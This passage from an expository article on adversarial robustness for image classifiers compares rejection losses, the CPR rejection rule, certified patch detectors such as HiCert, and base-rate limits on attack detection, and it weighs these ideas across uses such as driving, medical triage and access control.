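Chen and colleagues therefore introduce a rejection loss ℓ(r), the cost of rejecting an image with a perturbation of size r. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the cost of a wrong label, and it never increases as r grows. They study two forms:

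- The **step loss** is 1 up to a chosen fraction of the budget and 0 beyond it.
- The **ramp loss** is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget. A larger exponent t makes it fall faster.

With a budget of 8/255, rejecting a perturbed image costs:

| Rejection loss | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free for every perturbed image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step, cut-off 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
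| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Always as bad as an error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total robust loss of a system g combines these costs with those of wrong labels:

$$L(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon} \max\Big(\mathbb{1}\{g(\hat{x}) \notin \{y,\bot\}\},\ \mathbb{1}\{g(\hat{x})=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,\hat{x}))\Big)\right].$$

An image's loss is 1 if any perturbation within the attacker's budget gets a wrong label accepted. Otherwise, it equals the loss for rejecting the smallest perturbation that the system rejects. For example, if that perturbation has size 2/255, the ramp loss with t = 1 is 0.75.

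An operator may not know the right rejection loss in advance, so Chen and colleagues also define a robust error curve. For each fraction a of the perturbation budget ε, R(a) is the share of images for which the system either accepts and misclassifies some perturbation within ε or rejects some perturbation within aε. R(0) is therefore one minus robust accuracy with detection, while R(1) counts every rejection as an error. For a step loss with cut-off a, the total robust loss is R(a). For the ramp loss with exponent t = 1, it is the area under the curve, and larger exponents give more weight to the part of the curve near zero.

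### How much can rejection help when it has a cost?

Take an ordinary classifier and reject every image within a distance bε of its decision boundary. Suppose that a rejection counts as an error up to a perturbation of aε and is free beyond that. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly, an attacker can still cause an error in two ways:

- A perturbation of at most aε moves the image into the rejection band. The boundary must then be within (a + b)ε of the clean image.
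- A perturbation of at most ε makes the system accept a wrong label. The perturbed image must then be more than bε past the boundary, so the boundary is within (1 − b)ε of the clean image.

Neither can happen if the classifier is robust up to the larger of these two distances, so

$$R(a) \le R^{\epsilon'}_{\text{adv}}(f), \qquad \epsilon' = \max\{(a+b)\epsilon,\ (1-b)\epsilon\},$$

where f is the classifier without rejection. A wider band increases the first distance and reduces the second. The best band makes them equal, which gives

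$$b = \frac{1-a}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{1+a}{2}\,\epsilon.$$

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Redgrave and Czajka tested shows what this could mean at a budget of 8/255. The last column is its robust accuracy at the required distance, with the two middle values interpolated:

| Rejection is free beyond | Best band | Robustness the classifier needs | Accuracy the system could reach |
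|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 66% |
| 2/255 (a = 0.25) | 3/255 | 5/255 | about 61% |
| 4/255 (a = 0.5) | 2/255 | 6/255 | about 56% |
| 8/255 (a = 1) | none | 8/255 | 46% |

The first row shows Tramèr's factor of two. The gain shrinks steadily as more rejections count as errors and disappears when all of them do. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two labels, but the argument for the upper bound works for any number of labels.

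The bound is also provably tight, so no other way of choosing what to reject can beat it in general. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are 10 steps apart, and a = 0.25. Some image between them is 2 steps from the cat and 8 steps from the dog. The system must label it "cat", because rejecting a cat at 2 steps counts as an error, but it must also not label it "cat", because it could be an attacked dog. A classifier that has to be robust to 5/255 (5 steps) without rejection fails on the same pair, because the midpoint is 5 steps from each photograph.

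A band that works well under one rejection loss can be useless under another. Suppose a classifier gets every clean image right, and the images' distances from its boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 16 steps. At a budget of 8 steps, it fails on half of them without rejection. A band of 4 steps is best when rejections add no loss, but suppose they are scored by the ramp loss with t = 1. The system fails on the 25% of images within 4 steps of the boundary. The attacker can also get the 50% between 4 and 12 steps away rejected, at an average loss of 0.5. The total loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as without rejection. A band of 2 steps reduces it to 0.44.

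### Rejecting inconsistent predictions

Chen and colleagues turned this construction into a practical rule called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It rejects an image if a short PGD search around it finds a different label, as do Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule and the detectors by Palumbo and colleagues and by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, CPR takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055 (1.4 on the 0–255 pixel scale). The researchers chose this radius so that CPR would reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. On MNIST, the radius is 0.1 and the limit on these rejections is 1%.

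The evaluation used two kinds of adaptive attack. Some looked for small perturbations that the system would reject, mainly by lowering the classifier's confidence. Others looked for a wrong label that CPR's search would fail to overturn, by raising that label's probability both on the attacked image and on the image that the search produces from it. The second kind mattered for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with CPR, whose robust accuracy with detection was 60.7% under AutoAttack and 57.4% under the best adaptive attack. The researchers ran many attacks on each of 1,000 test images and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded.

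The next table shows the total robust loss at the training budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. In the "free" columns, rejecting a clean image adds to the loss, but rejecting a perturbed image does not.

| System | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, ramp (t = 1) | MNIST, free | MNIST, ramp (t = 1) |
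|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES without rejection | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| TRADES, rejecting low confidence | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.723 | 0.992 | 0.168 | 0.972 |
| Estimated true-label probability (Pang and colleagues) | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.088 | 0.131 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.457 | 0.042 | 0.292 |

CPR clearly helped on CIFAR-10. Its loss was the same for every step cut-off from 0 to 0.2, as the theorem predicts. The band is only 17.5% of the budget, so an attacker who can get an image rejected with a small perturbation can usually get a wrong label accepted with a larger one. The ramp figures are less exact because Chen and colleagues used a straight line between half the budget and the full budget instead of measuring the curve there. At 16/255, twice the training budget, CPR's loss under free rejection was 0.781, compared with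 0.849 for rejecting low-confidence images, so CPR still failed on more than three-quarters of the images.

CPR rejected 9.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The accuracies before and after rejection imply that these rejections included correct classifications, amounting to a little over 4% of all the clean images, and mistakes, amounting to about 5.5%, or just under a third of the network's mistakes. CPR is therefore also a modest detector of ordinary errors.

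On MNIST, CPR had the lowest loss when rejection carried no penalty, but under the ramp loss its loss was nearly three times that of not rejecting. With perturbations of up to 0.3, the attacks could make the system reject or mislabel 99.6% of the digits. The same network without CPR labelled 89.3% of them correctly under AutoAttack. Most of these rejections therefore discarded digits that the network could still classify.

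CPR was much more useful on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. The adversarially trained networks that rejected low-confidence inputs failed on every digit, while TRADES with CPR had a loss of 0.133 when rejections were not penalized and 0.353 under the ramp loss. Training had kept the decision boundary about 0.3 away from most digits, and an attacker has to move another 0.1 past it to leave the rejection band. These distances add up to 0.4, so a slightly larger budget might undo much of the gain.

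### Should the cost fall as the perturbation grows?

Chen and colleagues reduce the loss for rejecting an image as the perturbation grows, because small perturbations should leave an image classifiable, while large ones often make a correct label impossible. But perturbation size is only a rough guide to whether an image can still be classified, because images differ widely in how large a perturbation changes their label. Redgrave and Czajka's network still labels many CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, the full budget. Rejecting one of these images at that size discards a correct label, yet the ramp loss is 0. If another image gets a wrong label after a change of 1/255, rejecting it prevents an error, but the ramp loss with t = 1 is 0.875. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss could also depend on the image and leave this to future work.

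The ramp loss also combines the disruption caused by the fallback with the chance that the label would have been right, and an operator might want to keep these two quantities separate. A driver who has to take over from the car is interrupted just as much whether the sign has changed by 1 step or by 8. The chance that the label would have been right depends on the image as well as on the perturbation.

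A system can decide whether to reject an image by comparing the risk of a wrong answer with a fixed penalty for rejection. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c, a number below one half, for a rejection. If the top label has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should reject when p is below 1 − c, which is known as Chow's rule. With c = 0.2, the system should accept a heavily perturbed image whose label is 95% likely to be right and reject an untouched one whose label is only 60% likely to be right. Operators can apply the rule without knowing the size of the perturbation, which they can't measure without the original image. But they need a reliable estimate of p, and an attacker can make the classifier's own confidence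 useless for this purpose.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes rejection penalties that vary by class, so an operator could set a higher penalty for rejecting a stop sign than a parking sign. It also describes methods that need no explicit penalty and instead fix either the share of cases the system must answer (its coverage) or a maximum error rate. *AbstainGNN* (2026), which classifies graphs rather than images, draws a similar distinction between a penalty set in advance and a required coverage, and cites a theoretical analysis of how the two are equivalent. A hospital whose doctors can review 50 scans a day might find a coverage target easier to set than a penalty.

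*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes rejecting an input because its label is ambiguous from rejecting it because the training data contained little or nothing similar. A system could flag a perturbed image of a cat as novel even though its label is clear. Chow's rule would accept this image if the probability of "cat" were high enough, but a novelty detector would reject it.

A fixed cost can also be applied to Chen and colleagues' worst-case results. If every rejection costs c, the total robust loss is approximately

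$$R(0) + c\,\big(R(1) - R(0)\big),$$

ignoring a small correction for clean images that the system rejects. For TRADES with CPR on CIFAR-10, R(0) is 0.429 and R(1) is about 0.541, while the network without rejection has a loss of 0.513. CPR is therefore worth using if a rejection costs less than about 75% of an error. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, R(0) is 0.042, R(1) is 0.996 and the loss without rejection is 0.107, so CPR is worth using only if a rejection costs less than about 7% of an error.

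## When does it matter that an input was attacked?

Rejecting a legible digit is a loss only if somebody wanted it read. For some attacked images, no honest person needs the label, and knowing that the image was attacked can then matter more than knowing what it shows.

### When a correct label has no use

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, distinguish two ways an attacked image can reach a classifier. Either the attacker perturbs one of their own images and submits it, or the attacker intercepts an image sent by an honest person and perturbs it on the way. Miller et al. argue that a correct label is worth having only if both the person who supplied the image and the person who will receive the answer are honest.

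Suppose an attacker submits a perturbed photograph of a cat to an online labelling service. The attacker already knows it shows a cat, and nobody else will see the answer. Returning "cat" helps no customer and tells the attacker that the perturbation failed, so the service loses nothing by refusing to answer. Miller and colleagues add that refusing may also reveal the least to someone querying the classifier to copy it.

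The condition about who supplied the image seems too strict. A spammer who perturbs an explicit photograph to get it past a platform's filter also supplies their own image, but the platform needs the label "explicit" to block it. The argument works when no honest person or system acts on the output, whoever supplied the image.

An attacker who intercepts images is also at a disadvantage because they usually don't know the true label. They can force the classifier to change its answer, but if the original answer was wrong, the change may correct it. Someone who alters a road sign doesn't have this problem, because they can read the sign first.

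### What a failed attack is worth

Attack detection can also help when honest users do need labels, because attackers often fail before they succeed. In a hypothetical case, each attempt has a 10% chance of changing the label, and the operator blocks a sender after the first flag. An attack detector catches 95% of attempts, whether or not they succeed. A reliability detector catches 95% of wrong labels and never flags a correct one. An attacker who keeps trying gets a wrong label accepted before being blocked about 0.5% of the time with the attack detector. With the reliability detector, the figure is 5%, because it does not flag the nine in ten attempts that leave the label correct.

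Even a failed attack can provide evidence of how it was made or which device was compromised. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) treats identifying the attack algorithm and its settings as a finer-grained kind of detection. *Sitatapatra* (2019) proposes training each copy of a classifier slightly differently. An attack built on one copy then leaves traces of that copy in the image, so the owner can identify the compromised device. The researchers trained a separate classifier on 5,000 attacked images to recognise the source, tested it on 10,000 others, and found that large, coarse perturbations were easier to trace.

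Some detection can happen after the system has answered. *NeuroTrace* (2026) detects attacks from a record of how activity passes between a network's layers. Making the record takes time, so the paper recommends the method mainly for offline audits, forensic analysis and incident response. The detector was trained on every family of attacks in the paper's main comparison, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would work against an adaptive attacker.

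### When someone needs the answer

None of this helps a user who needs the label now. If a perturbed scan still gets the right label, refusing it makes the patient wait instead of getting a correct answer. An attacker could also cause such refusals on purpose, as in Chen and colleagues' speed-limit example.

Miller and colleagues concede that correct classification matters when the answer goes to the honest sender or another intended recipient, a situation they say may be common. In high-stakes uses, they would still refuse to classify an attacked input. They argue that a hospital shouldn't diagnose from a tampered scan and should take a new one. This is reasonable, since tampering may mislead a doctor in ways that the label doesn't reveal. But distrusting the scan doesn't require withholding the label, because the system can give the doctor both the label and a warning.

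### What must a patch detector flag?

Researchers who build detectors for adversarial patches disagree about a related question. The attacker may put one small square patch anywhere in the image. A detector certifies a clean image if it provably warns about every patched version that meets some condition. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, describe two conditions in use. Here x is the clean image, x′ the patched one, f the classifier and y the true label of x:

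- **Harm:** the detector must warn if f(x′) ≠ y.
- **Change:** the detector must warn if f(x′) ≠ f(x).

These are the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions of an adversarial example, applied to warnings. The two are equivalent whenever the classifier labels the clean image correctly.

The harm definition and the change definition give different results for a sign that warns of a cliff but that the classifier already mistakes for a "no limit" sign. Suppose the unpatched sign triggers a warning. An attacker adds a patch that stops the warning without changing the wrong label, so the car receives "no limit" as a trusted answer. The harm definition requires a warning for the patched sign, but the change definition doesn't, because the label is the same as before.

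Most certified detectors use masks, arranged so that at least one mask covers any possible patch. The classifier labels a copy of the image under each mask, and the system warns if any copy's label differs from that of the full image. Suppose all the masked copies of a clean cat photograph get the label "cat", and a patch changes the full image's label to "dog". A mask that covers the patch leaves the same pixels visible as it did on the clean photograph, so that copy still gets "cat" and the system warns.

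Under the harm definition, this proof requires the classifier to give every masked copy the true label, which almost never happens when it mislabels the full image. Zhou and colleagues found that the basic method could certify only one of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images. Methods that use the change definition avoid this problem only because their guarantee doesn't cover wrong labels that an attack leaves unchanged.

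HiCert, the detector proposed in the 2025 paper, also uses the classifier's confidence. It certifies a clean image if every masked copy that gets a wrong label has a confidence below a threshold. When running, it warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image, or the same label with a confidence below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the copy of the cliff sign with the patch masked gets "no limit" with a confidence of 0.6. The patch cannot affect this copy, so the confidence stays at 0.6 and HiCert warns.

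The next table shows the results per 1,000 clean ImageNet images, for patches covering 2% of the image:

| | Basic masking | HiCert, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a guarantee against harm | 693 | 938 |
| Correct labels accepted | 693 | 424 |
| Correct labels rejected | 132 | 401 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 66 | 11 |

HiCert stops 55 more ordinary mistakes than basic masking does, but it also rejects 269 more correct labels, or about five for each additional mistake it stops. The extra rejections may be worth it if patch attacks are likely. In one test with real attacks on ImageNet, HiCert caught every harmful version the attack produced for 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for basic masking.

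The harm definition is better for anyone who has to act on the label, since a car that reads "no limit" at a cliff is in danger whether or not the label changed. It also brings patch detection closer to reliability detection, because HiCert warns about many mistakes on unpatched images. The practical advantage of the change definition is that designers can check it on images without knowing their true labels. Both guarantees start from a clean image, whereas *MRCert* (2026) works on certifying images that arrive already patched.

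Both definitions allow a warning about a harmless patch. *CrossCert*, an earlier paper from the same group (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), adds a guarantee for users who need an answer. It calls an image certifiably unwavering if every patched version provably keeps the clean image's label and triggers no warning. The system runs two different methods for recovering the original label and cross-checks their results. With a vision transformer, it gave this guarantee and a correct label for up to 44.68% of ImageNet images and 78.75% of CIFAR-10 images.

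### How many alarms would be real?

If attacks are rare, even an accurate attack detector raises mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a service receives a million images, 100 of which are attacks. Its attack detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of other images. A reliability detector with the same rates looks for wrong labels, and the classifier makes 50,000 ordinary errors. (The few errors caused by attacks hardly affect its totals.)

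| | Attack detector | Reliability detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to find | 100 | 50,000 |
| Real alarms | 95 | 47,500 |
| False alarms | 49,995 | 47,500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.2% | 50% |

The two detectors are equally accurate, but ordinary errors are 500 times as common as attacks. For half of the attack detector's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or one image in 10,500. The lowest rate Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported for their Lipschitz-margin detectors was 2.8%.

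Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting break-ins. The University of Texas at Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives a milder case in which 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time. About 92% of the alarms are then false, and the lecture warns that people ignore or disable a system that raises too many. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms.

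Waiting for several alarms from the same account before investigating helps if attackers send many images. Suppose the million images come from 10,000 accounts with 100 images each, and one account sends all 100 attacks. That account sets off about 95 alarms, while an honest one sets off about five. If the operator investigates only accounts with at least 20 alarms, the chance of investigating even one honest account is about one in a thousand. Like a statistical test on a batch, this count can show that an attack is under way even though each alarm is weak evidence. But this calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and a user with an unusual camera could trigger one on every picture. An attacker could also stay below 20 alarms per account by spreading the images over many accounts.

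Which detector is more useful depends on how much harm its alarms could prevent, as well as on the share of those alarms that are real. One forged face at a secure door may do more harm than thousands of mislabelled holiday photographs.

### A guarantee for any test images

An attacker who finds one misclassified image that a fixed detector misses can submit it repeatedly. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that covers this case, for a system that receives a whole batch of images before deciding which to label. The attacker may use any images, with no limit on how much they are perturbed.

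The procedure has three steps:

1. The system receives n training images with one of two correct labels, such as "explicit" or "ordinary", and trains a classifier.
2. Another n images arrive from the same source. An attacker who knows the classifier, the training images and the algorithm replaces as many of the new images as they like.
3. The system sees the resulting batch without labels and chooses which images to reject.

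With probability at least 1 − δ, two shares are then both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

One is the share of the batch that the system accepts and mislabels. The other is the share of the n images from step 2 that the system would reject in their original form, before the attack. The number d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of possible classifiers is. With d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the limit is about 2%.

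The algorithm looks for a second classifier in the family that agrees with the first on all the training images but disagrees with it on many images in the batch. It rejects the images they disagree on, and repeats this until no such classifier remains. The proof assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the family. If the system still accepted too many images with wrong labels, the true rule would disagree with the first classifier on many of them, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training image, so it seldom rejects unaltered new images from the same source.

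The system doesn't need to know which images the attacker replaced, because the limit on errors covers the whole batch. If the attacker replaced 3% of the images and ε* is 2%, the system rejects at most 5% of the batch, and the unaltered images it rejects make up at most 2% of the batch. It also doesn't matter why an image is strange. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 and then given scans from patients with COVID-19. The new scans might look normal individually but suspicious as a group.

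The guarantee is weak against rare attacks and works best when an attacker submits many adversarial images. In a batch of a million images, a limit of 2% allows 20,000 wrong labels, so all 100 attacks in the base-rate example could succeed. The guarantee also requires a lot of data for a flexible classifier. With d at one million, a limit of 5% would require tens of billions of labelled images. The correct label for a given image must stay the same between training and use. If even the best classifier in the family errs on 5% of images, no algorithm can guarantee that both errors and rejections stay below about 8%.

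### Four uses compared

The value of an attack report depends on whether anyone can act on it, and the cost of a refusal depends on the fallback:

| Use | Fallback | Cost of refusing a correct label | Use of an attack report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Other sensors, slowing down, a safe stop | High, because the car must act within seconds | Little for the car at that moment; the road authority can replace the sign |
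| Medical triage | A doctor's reading or a new scan | Delay and staff time | High if it reveals a breach of the hospital's network |
| Content moderation | Human review | Small per image, large over millions | Grounds for investigating an account |
| Access control | A second check or no entry | Usually a short wait | High, because it may be an attempted break-in |

Driving is the hardest case for attack detection. If a car pulled over whenever it detected an attack, as Miller and colleagues suggest, anyone with a sticker could stop traffic. Guarantees are also hard to get. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that none of 651 speed-limit images could be certified with an ordinarily trained network, because a mask over the digits makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Researchers are still pursuing attack detection for robots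 and vehicles, but *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) mostly measures how attacks degrade a network and reports no detection rates, so it is weak evidence that such detection works.

In medical triage, a new scan helps only if the attacker can't alter it too. Reporting the attack may therefore matter more than refusing to classify the scan, because the hospital then knows to secure its network before trusting further scans. If a new scan would take long, a doctor's reading is the better fallback for the patient.

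Attackers on platforms that moderate content supply the images and don't need to make subtle changes. Goldwasser and colleagues cite spammers who lay a large coloured rectangle over an explicit image. A detector for small perturbations could miss this, while a daily check of the whole batch might find it. Platforms also have to check that their systems don't unfairly reject images from some groups more often than others.

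The strongest case for detecting attacks is access control. Miller and colleagues point out that in a biometric system, such as face recognition, a wrong admission is far worse than a wrong refusal. If a guard can check a card, refusing an altered face is only a minor inconvenience to an honest visitor, even when the classifier identified the person correctly.

### Keeping the two signals separate

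An operator who wants both protections can compute a reliability score and an attack score for each image. The reliability score determines whether the system uses the label, and the attack score goes to a security log that counts alarms by account, device or location.

| | Low attack score | High attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Label looks reliable | Use the label | Use the label and log the alarm |
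| Label looks unreliable | Use the fallback | Use the fallback and log the alarm |

A car could then obey a perturbed "60" sign that it still reads correctly, and also report where the sign is. For a secure door, the designers could change the top right entry to a refusal.

The operator can't treat attack alarms and reliability scores as entirely separate, because an attacker may have fooled the reliability score too. In the base-rate example, one alarm raises the chance of an attack from 0.01% to only 0.19%, which is too little to justify discarding a label that looks reliable. But if an account sends 100 images and 95 of them raise alarms, the operator has good reason to stop trusting all its labels, including those with high reliability scores. The operator can then send that account's images to the fallback and keep returning labels to everyone else.
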